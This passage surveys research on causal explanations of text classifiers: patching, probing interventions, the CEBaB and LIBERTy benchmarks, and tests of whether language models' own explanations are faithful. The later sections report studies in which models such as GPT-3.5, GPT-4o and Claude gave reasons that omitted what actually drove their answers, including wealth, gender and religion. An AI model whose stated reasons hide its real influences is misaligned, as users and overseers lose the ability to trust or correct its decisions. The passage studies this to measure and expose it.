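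One attention head in the last layer had by far the largest direct effect, and two heads in the layer before it had smaller ones. A second round of patching showed that these heads depended mainly on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and especially on the first. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve information about the actor, and the late heads then move it to the position where the model makes its prediction.

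To measure how much of the effect this pathway explains, they left the random name in the text and replaced only the pathway's values with those from the run with the bad actor's name. On positive reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%, and the replaced values alone lowered it to 72.1%. The pathway therefore reproduced a little over half of the drop, and the rest must have come through other parts of the model.

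Switching off the heads that most strongly favoured one label raised accuracy on positive reviews with the "bad" actor by 18.5 points to 81.4%, almost the same as with the original actor. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by at most 0.6 points, so the heads did little else that mattered for this task. But accuracy on negative reviews with the "good" actor was still 11.3 points lower than with the original actor. Some of the actor's influence probably passes through other heads, and Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for missing ones.

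A planted name is an easy case, because it occupies a few known tokens and the researchers could replace it without changing anything else. They leave open whether models process other shortcuts the same way. For a concept spread across a review, such as service, there may be no small set of heads to find.

### Testing the interventions themselves

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, directly measured whether such changes work as intended. They tested BERT on choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door". The concept to change was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. A good intervention should change the subject's number fully, which they call completeness, and leave the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged, which they call selectivity. They scored both from 0 to 1,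 using separate classifiers trained on other sentences.

In BERT's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same linear classifiers but pushes the vector to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Methods that follow a neural network's gradients were also fairly complete, but their selectivity was at most 0.40. These gradient-based methods did better than AlterRep in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, but no method was reliable in all twelve.

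These results favour replacement over removal, but INLP may have scored low either because it leaves much of the concept in place or because the classifiers used to evaluate it fail on vectors unlike any they were trained on. Canby and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so a vector with the subject's number erased does not correspond to any sentence, whereas a vector changed from singular to plural can correspond to a sentence with "boys" in place of "boy".

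The classifier under study has the same problem as the classifiers used to judge the intervention. If its prediction changes after a concept is erased, the cause may be the missing concept or the unusual vector, much as masking half the words in a review can make a classifier's prediction unreliable. Replacement reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even when every inserted value comes from a real text, as in path patching, no real text may produce that combination of values. The most direct check is to compare the effects of the altered vectors with those of careful text edits, if an analyst can write even a few dozen.

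## Comparing concept explanations with known causal effects

Explanation methods can be tested on pairs of texts that differ in one concept. Researchers run the classifier on both texts, and the difference between the outputs is the actual effect of the change. The explanation method gets only the first text and a description of the change, such as "service from negative to positive", and estimates the effect. Its score depends on how close the estimate is to the actual effect, averaged over all pairs. A few dozen careful edits are enough to check one estimate, and a few thousand are enough to compare explanation methods.

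### Two scores

Abraham and colleagues call their score the ICaCE error. For a classifier f, an explanation method M and a change from c to c′, it is

ICaCE error = average over pairs (x, x′) of dist( f(x′) − f(x), M(x, c → c′) )

Both the actual effect and the estimate are lists with one number per label, so there are several ways to measure the distance between them. Cosine distance compares only their directions, meaning which labels gain probability and which lose it. The norm difference compares only their overall sizes. L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both. Suppose that better service changes the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by −0.30, +0.10 and +0.20. Three invented estimates would score as follows:

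| Estimated effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15, +0.05, +0.10 (half the size) | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| −0.20, −0.10, +0.30 (right size, wrong labels) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| +0.30, −0.10, −0.20 (reversed) | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Each error reported below is the mean of the three distances, where 0 is perfect. A mean of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a very crude method would score on the same data.

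Many explanation methods return importance scores on their own scale, so the scores can't be subtracted from a change in probability. Order-faithfulness avoids this problem by using only rankings. To turn it into a score, Toker and colleagues take one text and two possible changes, subtract one actual effect from the other, do the same with the two estimated effects, and compute the share of labels for which the two differences have the same sign.

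Suppose better food would change the three probabilities by −0.40, +0.15 and +0.25. The food effect minus the service effect is then −0.10, +0.05 and +0.05. If a method estimates these differences as −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02, two of the three signs are correct and the score is 0.67. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the signs gives about 0.5. A method that often predicts exactly the same effect for two changes could score well below 0.5, because a difference of zero matches neither sign.

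### What the order-faithfulness theorem assumes

Gat and colleagues define order-faithfulness for averages instead of single texts. A method S is order-faithful if, for any two changes,

E[S(change 1)] > E[S(change 2)] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

where E averages over the datasets that the analyst might have drawn. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, has two halves. Methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this condition, and for any purely observational method there is a situation in which it fails.

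The first half follows from the definition of an approximate counterfactual, under which the errors average zero. Averaging over many texts therefore gives the mean output under do(C = c′). The same holds for c, so the difference between the two averages is the CaCE. A method that is right on average about every effect also ranks those effects correctly.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because if the errors average zero, the estimates are right on average. A weaker assumption would be enough to preserve the ranking. The ranking would not change if every estimate were too high by 0.1, and in general it holds as long as the two biases differ by less than the two effects do. It is therefore fairly safe only when the effects are very different in size.

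For the second half, suppose a method uses only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the recorded values of the concept, and correctly estimates that better food raises a classifier's output by 0.3 and less noise raises it by 0.2. Suppose also that restaurants are cheap exactly when their food is bad, and that nobody recorded the price. A second classifier returns the same output as the first, plus 0.2 if the food is bad and minus 0.2 if the restaurant is cheap. These adjustments always cancel in the collected reviews, so the data are identical for both classifiers and the method must give the same answer for both. But an intervention that improves the food leaves the restaurant cheap. The effect of food on the second classifier is therefore only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than the effect of noise, so the method ranks food and noise wrongly for that classifier.

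(This example follows the construction of Gat and colleagues with the signs of the two adjustments exchanged. As printed, their signs would increase the larger effect instead of reversing the order.)

The second classifier needs the price, and the proof gives it direct access to the hidden variable, whereas a real text classifier has only the text. Gat and colleagues suggest that the hidden variable could instead act through some modification of the text, but then an analyst who thought of it might be able to record it. The example also requires a perfect correlation between price and food. It shows that no observational method is safe in every situation, but it doesn't show that such methods usually fail. LIME and SHAP fall outside the theorem's definition of an observational method because they run the classifier on altered texts.

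### Restaurant reviews edited by people

The theorem does not show whether real rewrites and matches are good enough. To test explanation methods on real text, Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB in 2022 from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the service negative or removing it, and had to leave everything else unchanged. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled what each text said about food, service, ambiance and noise. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal.

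That check covers only the four listed aspects, and some edits changed more. Abraham and colleagues print a small random sample of pairs. In one, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which supposedly changes the ambiance from negative to not mentioned. The rating rises from one star to five because the edit reversed the writer's whole opinion. In another, "a HOTEL restaurant" becomes "an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the noise but removes the mention of a hotel. A method that correctly isolated the effect of ambiance or noise would be penalized on these pairs.

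Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised BERT's rating about as much as people's for food and more than people's for service, as the first section showed. But deleting a complaint about the food raised people's ratings by 1.37 stars and BERT's by only 1.00, and deleting praise of the noise level lowered people's ratings by 0.47 and BERT's by 0.23. A classifier can thus agree with people about one change to a concept and disagree about another, which is a good reason to score each change separately. CEBaB has 24 such changes, because each of its four aspects can change from any of three values to either of the other two.

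Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers on only one version of each review. A classifier trained on both an original and its edit might have learned the effect of the edit directly, and so been unlike classifiers trained on ordinary data. They tested six existing explanation methods, including TCAV, CausaLM and INLP, and added a simple baseline, Approx, which matches reviews on their predicted concepts. Approx was the best method overall for both the direction and the size of effects. Only INLP and S-Learner equalled it on any of the three distances. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects, then changes one aspect in the regression's input.

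This is a poor result for the published methods, but the comparison was uneven. Approx and S-Learner were told whether the service was supposed to improve or get worse and had predicted labels for every aspect. TCAV, ConceptSHAP (which divides credit among concepts by Shapley values) and CausaLM were given neither. CausaLM and INLP are also designed to estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they cannot distinguish a change to praise from a change to criticism. Some of their error arises because they estimate a different effect from the one tested. Still, an analyst who wants to know the effect of better service needs a method that can estimate it.

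### Rewriting wins on human edits

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare rewriting with several kinds of matching. The table gives the mean error over all 24 changes and five classifiers (three small fine-tuned models such as BERT and two Llama 2 chat models).

| Method | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting: T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting: ChatGPT with three example edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
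| Rewriting: ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching: encoder trained on counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching: same predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching: ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching: encoder trained to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Approx reduces the error by 0.08 compared with using a random review, and the specially trained encoder reduces it by 0.14. Every form of rewriting gives less than half the error of a random review. Much of the error in matching is noise from individual texts. Averaging over ten random reviews gives a lower error than using one review that Approx selected for its concepts.

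Matching also depends on whether the candidates include good counterfactuals. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error of their trained encoder fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The encoder could therefore select a good counterfactual when one was available, but ordinary collections of reviews seldom contain one.

Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, where the classifier predicts the writer's stance and the concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and ChatGPT wrote the rewrites being tested. Rewriting again had the lowest average error, at 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for a random tweet. The test favoured rewriting because the reference texts were themselves rewrites by a similar language model, as Gat and colleagues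 acknowledge, and because the candidates for matching were always about a different subject from the original tweet.

On tweets, rewrites did better than matches mainly in estimating the size of effects, not their direction. For the classifier with the weaker effects, a single rewrite had an L2 error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for a match from the trained encoder, but their cosine distances were closer, at 0.74 and 0.84. When true effects are small, a rewrite that barely changes the classifier's output will have a small L2 error even if it raises the probability of the wrong labels.

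### Texts generated from known equations

Toker and colleagues wanted reference texts that did not depend on anyone's judgment of how a text should be edited. For LIBERTy, published in January 2026, they wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks: predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience workplace violence, diagnosing a disease from a forum post, and rating a job applicant from a personal statement (which they call a CV). Because they chose the equations, they can calculate what would have happened if one concept had been different.

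In the CV data, for example, education has four levels, from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate:

education = round( 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise ), kept between 0 and 3

Each characteristic has a numerical code. For example, a white woman (race 2, gender 0) in the middle age group (1) with a noise value of 0.1 has a sum of 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which gives a bachelor's degree (1). The counterfactual for gender changes gender to 1 and keeps the noise, so the sum becomes 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 = 1.7, which gives a master's degree (2). The new education level then enters the equations for work experience, socioeconomic status and the rest. Toker and colleagues argue that a test of explanations needs only a known process, because the explanations concern the classifier, so they do not present these equations as a description of the world.

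GPT-4o writes a text of 300 to 350 words from the final values, a template that sets the structure, and a persona with details such as hobbies or reasons for choosing a career. The template and persona stay the same for the counterfactual. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so random word choice adds no differences between the two versions.

Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They judged that 94.2% of the concept values were stated or implied in the text, but only 84.7% in the CVs, possibly because GPT-4o handles socially sensitive characteristics more cautiously. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world, and CVs again scored lowest, at 4.07.

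The classifiers were fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5, plus Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which received only instructions. Each cell gives the error (lower is better), then the order-faithfulness (higher is better).

| Method | All three tasks | CVs | Disease | Workplace violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.76 |
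| Matching: similar concept probabilities | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.73 |
| Matching: same predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Matching: ordinary sentence encoder | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
| Erasure with LEACE | – | – | 0.65 / 0.46 | – |

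Rewriting was clearly the best method on CEBaB, but here its average error is higher than that of every kind of matching. LEACE also does badly, but its score of 0.65 is not comparable with the 0.55 for rewriting, because Toker and colleagues could apply LEACE only to the three fine-tuned models and only to the disease data, where erasing a symptom can stand for not having it. On those models and that task, rewriting averaged 0.59 for error and 0.47 for order-faithfulness, so the two methods were close. According to their description of the LEACE experiment, the researchers also fitted the erasure to vectors from the model's last layer but applied it at the embedding layer, where the vectors may be quite different. If so, the score is weak evidence about LEACE itself.

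The methods did somewhat better at ranking whole concepts by their average effect. Matching with the label-trained encoder put 78% to 88% of concept pairs in the right order, depending on the task. Rewriting got 77% right for workplace violence but only 48% for disease. ConceptSHAP got 33% to 45% right, which is below the 50% expected from random ordering.

### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. CEBaB's annotators made small edits to short reviews, and a language model asked for a counterfactual does much the same, so a high score on CEBaB may mainly show that the model edits as people do. The CEBaB results partly support this view, since the best rewriter was the one trained on human edits, but ChatGPT did nearly as well without seeing any. For a short review, a careful human edit is also a reasonable definition of changing only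 the service, so agreement with it is still meaningful.

In LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes each reference counterfactual from scratch, so small differences in the instructions can change other parts of the text. In one printed pair, only the concept of socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium, but the second CV also says that the applicant has taken opportunities "to lead teams", which the first does not mention. Under LIBERTy's definition, this addition is part of the effect, because GPT-4o belongs to the process that generates the data. Most people who ask how an applicant's background affects a hiring model would regard it as an accident of the writing. A rewriter that changed only the background would score lower for omitting the leadership claim.

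Matching has an advantage here because GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the candidate texts, from the same kinds of templates and personas, so a match is written in the same style as the reference text. Gemini did the rewriting. Toker and colleagues regard the shared origin as a strength of matching, and it is one whenever an analyst has many texts from the population under study. But it also means that the comparison of matching with rewriting is partly a comparison of GPT-4o's prose with Gemini's. Repeating the test with GPT-4o as the rewriter would show how much this difference affects the results.

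The researchers also blame the fact that a language model has no access to the equations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Approx doesn't follow the equations either, yet it beats rewriting on all three tasks. Approx looks for texts in which every other concept is unchanged, including the mediators that the equations would have changed.

The disease data account for much of the reversal. On the other two tasks, rewriting has an average error of about 0.50, the same as matching with an ordinary sentence encoder. Some of the order-faithfulness scores for disease are also suspiciously low. For Llama 3.1, rewriting scored 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Small edits may often have left Llama's output unchanged, producing ties that count as errors. Averaged over the other four models and all three tasks, rewriting scored about 0.54, better than 0.49 but still behind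 every kind of matching.

One problem with the winning method is that its encoder is the same kind of model as one of the classifiers it has to explain: both are DeBERTa models fine-tuned to predict the label. The method's error was 0.16 for that classifier, compared with 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. An ordinary sentence encoder, not trained on the task, had errors of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.53 on the same three classifiers. Training the encoder on the label reduced the error by 0.33 for the DeBERTa classifier but by only 0.05 for GPT-4o. On the CVs, rewriting had a lower error for GPT-4o than any form of matching (0.43, against 0.50 for the label-trained encoder), although its order-faithfulness was slightly worse (0.60 against 0.65). Someone who wants to explain a large commercial model should give more weight to the GPT-4o figures than to the overall average of 0.34.

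It is also unclear why a label-trained encoder should work. Such an encoder tends to place texts with the same label close together, so the nearest match should usually get about the same prediction as the original, and the estimated effect should be close to zero. The results on CEBaB fit this expectation. The label-trained encoder had the same average error there as a random review, and was worse than a random review at predicting the direction of effects for all five classifiers. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder finds more meaningful neighbours because it learns features relevant to the task, but this would also apply to CEBaB's restaurant reviews. Until someone explains the difference, this encoder's success needs repeating on other data. The simpler matching methods have a better record, since Approx did reasonably well on both benchmarks.

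Neither benchmark shows which method is best in general. CEBaB mostly tests small changes to short texts in which one aspect doesn't influence another, while LIBERTy tests changes that spread through a known process. An analyst with a new classifier can decide whether reference edits should show direct or total effects, write them for a small sample of texts, and check whether rewriting or matching comes closer to the edits' effects.

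### How much language models respond to demographic concepts

Researchers can also use known counterfactuals to measure a classifier's sensitivity without an explanation method. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in probability over all labels, which gives a number between 0 and 2 for each text, and then average over texts. The last row of the table gives each concept's effect on the applicant's true rating according to the equations.

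| CV classifier | Race | Gender | Age | Education | Work experience | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, instructions only | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Effect in the equations | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o and Llama responded less than the fine-tuned DeBERTa to race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues think the likely reason is that developers trained these models not to rely on such characteristics. GPT-4o's response was small even though it had explicit instructions to use demographic as well as professional information, which supports this explanation.

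Other figures fit less well. GPT-4o responded about as weakly to professional certificates as to gender. Llama's sensitivity in the workplace-violence task was between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including the nurse's department and seniority, so it seems to have been generally unresponsive. In the same task, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, more than the 0.48 in the equations and about twice DeBERTa's 0.35. The fine-tuned models had also learned from data in which race and gender affected the outcome by design, while GPT-4o and Llama had no examples to learn those effects from.

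We cannot tell from these figures how much a model discriminates. They are total effects, and changing the gender in a CV often changes the education too, so a model that responds only to education will appear sensitive to gender. The measure also adds up absolute changes, so GPT-4o or Llama might show a sensitivity of 0.2 for any rewritten text. Comparing each change with the change a paraphrase causes, as Yang and colleagues did for medical questions, would show how much is due to the concept.

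## When a language model explains its own classification

A language model prompted to classify texts can also generate an explanation of its answer, so the user needs no separate explanation method. For example, it can output a rejection of a job application followed by a paragraph about the applicant's lack of experience. Researchers test whether the stated reasons determined the answer by changing one thing in the text and checking whether the answer changes.

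In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a model's explanations can hide what influenced it. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), these hidden influences included a tendency to agree with the user's suggestions. One task used deliberately ambiguous questions from BBQ, a dataset that tests for social bias by asking which of two people fits a description. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, and found that models could use it to justify biased choices.

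Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and included a sentence about each applicant's strengths. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or character in over 80% of cases and age in over 60%, but never gender.

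### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general method:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, with their current values and plausible alternatives, and assigns each to a category such as "behaviour" or "identity".
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under study answers the original and each rewrite 50 times, explaining its answer each time.
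4. A statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential.
6. A second statistical model correlates the effects from step 4 with the rates from step 5.

The effect of a concept on the answers to question x is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the rewrites x′:

effect = average over x′ of Σ P(y | x′) log [ P(y | x′) / P(y | x) ]

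The sum runs over the possible answers y. It is zero when the rewrite leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they change more, in either direction. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between this effect and the share of explanations that present the concept as influential.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, and a question may contain as few as three concepts. Both statistical models are therefore hierarchical and Bayesian, so the estimate for each question also draws on data from the others. The first model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects that are similar in size across the dataset, though not necessarily in direction. If identity strongly affects many answers, the model raises its estimate of how much identity affects the next one. The second standardises both measures, so the slope of a regression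 line equals the correlation, and assumes the slopes for different questions are similar.

One BBQ item describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One of the men asks for help with the measurements while the other checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". Each cell gives the effect, then the share of explanations that present the concept as influential.

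| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Who was rich | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, although it had a large effect on the model's answers. They always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect. The ordinary correlation between its three pairs of numbers is −0.50, and using information from other questions changes the score to −0.34. Claude's three effects all round to 0.03, so its score of 0.45 probably reflects other questions more than this one.

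The individual rewrites show that the GPT models' explanations left out the influence of wealth. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models' explanations cited its ambiguity. But when GPT-4o removed the mention of the men's wealth, leaving the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered their training to avoid offensive answers. When the rewrite swapped which man was rich, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one, and its explanations again didn't mention wealth.

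Across 30 BBQ questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The oldest model surprisingly scored highest, though the intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The ranking is also a poor guide to harm. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of its safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often hid a social bias, which Matton and colleagues consider potentially worse.

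Scores were lower on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one question, the model has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old cheerleader who collapsed at practice. She is alert when she reaches hospital, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10), which had smaller effects.

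This example is reliable only if GPT-4o removed the patient's mental state and nothing else. The sentence that calls her alert also notes that she is anorexic, so if GPT-4o removed some of that information too, 0.32 is too high an estimate of the effect of her mental state. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

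### Larger and newer models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that larger models give more faithful explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into natural language inference and common-sense questions, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation contained the new word. In one example, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" moved Qwen2.5-72B from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but its explanation did not mention the word.

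Scoring explanations by the share of influential words they mention would give a perfect score to a model that repeats the whole input every time. Correlating influence with mentions prevents this, but the correlation also depends on how many of the inserted words are influential. Suppose explanations mention 90% of the influential words and 30% of the others. The correlation is 0.61 if half of all insertions are influential, but only 0.13 if there is one influential insertion for every hundred others, even though the explanations are no worse.

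Siegel and colleagues therefore asked for explanations of several lengths and measured how well a word's mention in an explanation separates influential words from the rest. Their score, F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1, and would be 0.80 in both versions of this example. Larger models scored higher within each model family.

Matton and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite. The choice of task may explain the difference. On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones that people would accept, so its explanation can be both faithful and convincing. Siegel and colleagues warn that their tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly hide reasons that people would disapprove of. BBQ is designed to bring out such reasons.

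In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. For each task, another language model read 30 applications, suggested concepts that might affect the decisions, and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one concept. A concept counted as a hidden influence if it significantly shifted the decisions and the deciding model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

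In hiring, the hidden influences changed the rate of interview offers by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Those involving gender or race favoured women and applicants presented as Black. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke better Spanish. But the models' stated reasons sometimes included such influences. In four of six versions of the gender test, Grok 4.1 Fast's stated reasons included gender too often for it to count as hidden.

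Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Claude wrote this reasoning before deciding, so the reasoning may have led to the decision. Religion may have affected how Claude described the debts, and that description may then have affected the decision. In that case the reasoning was a mediator, and someone reading it would not see that religion had influenced the description.

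Developers have since released stronger successors to all of these models, so the measured bias sizes may not apply to current systems. Anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test, because it requires only the model's answers and stated reasons.

### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A user can also ask a model what minimal edit to the text would change its answer. MiCE finds such edits by searching, but here the model has to predict its own behaviour. The user can easily test the prediction by giving the edited text to the same model in a new conversation.

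In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the smallest edit that changes their answer. Nobody can check every possible edit of an ordinary text, so they used short descriptions built from two to four facts. For example, a model had to say whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could ask the model about each one and find the house most similar to the original that got the other answer.

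They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by its range and averaging over the features. Take a house of 3,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and suppose the model would change its answer at 4,000 square feet. That edit has a distance of 0.03. If the model instead proposes the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64, which is 0.61 larger than necessary.

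Models often proposed larger edits than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house above the threshold, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. Its edits always changed its answer, but they averaged 0.42 larger than necessary for houses and 0.50 larger for a heart-disease task. Edits this large reveal almost nothing about where the model's answer changes. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edit instead, only about 40% of o3's edits changed its answer. Those that did averaged only 0.01 to 0.02 larger than necessary, depending on the task. Asking for the smallest edit also lowered the average success rate of seven models on an income task from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

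o3 picked the nearest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this failure. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if another model would judge the house. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. These results show that models are bad at predicting their own answers, which is not quite the same as giving false reasons. For example, a person may honestly report that price decided a purchase without knowing what price would have made them refuse.

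Earlier in 2025, in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on ordinary texts. The models had to rewrite each text so that they would give it a particular new label. On sentences from film reviews, six of the seven succeeded at least 84% of the time, but the successful rewrites differed from the original by 42% to 80% of its length. This looks like the pattern Mayne and colleagues later found, in which edits work because they are large.

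Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that the test must take place in a new conversation. They asked Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, to rewrite maths problems so that the answer would be a chosen number. When the model solved the rewritten problems in a new conversation, it never gave that number. It did so 86% of the time when it could still see the instruction, probably because it was repeating the number from there.

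Their results mostly contradict their statement that smaller models tended to succeed more often than larger ones. With the plain prompt and the test in a new conversation, the larger of two models from the same family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and the smaller in five, with one tie.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) supports the view that larger models do better. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models made minimal edits to film reviews and NLI premises, and the share of edits that changed the model's own label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, that share was 4% for the smallest Llama and 89% for the largest. These model families were already old by 2026, so the study is better evidence of a trend with size than of what current models can do.

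The largest Qwen model's edits changed its own label on 94% of film reviews and scored 0.78 for closeness, where 1 means an unchanged text. This may not contradict the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found, because closeness compares the edit with the original review, not with the smallest edit that would have changed the label, which is unknown. Film reviews may also be an easier test. Turning praise into criticism only requires knowing English, whereas changing a house-price prediction with a small edit requires knowing the values at which this particular model's prediction changes.

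Kalyvas and colleagues also had models name the important words first and then change only those. The edited words then overlapped more with those that human annotators had marked as evidence. But for the three largest Qwen models, the edits changed the label less often than with the plain prompt. For these models, the explanations looked more sensible to people but predicted the models' behaviour less well, so judging explanations by their plausibility can be misleading. Across all models, naming the words first raised the success rate in 11 of 20 comparisons.

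### Do the explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation that omits some influences could still help its readers. Researchers test this by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen a model's answer and explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed question.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. They altered the questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Other language models then predicted a model's answers to the altered questions, first without that model's explanation and then with it. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15.

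The explanations helped people much less. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of about 15 correct answers out of 700. Some of this gain may come from having more time to think, because participants saw the explanation only on their second attempt. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

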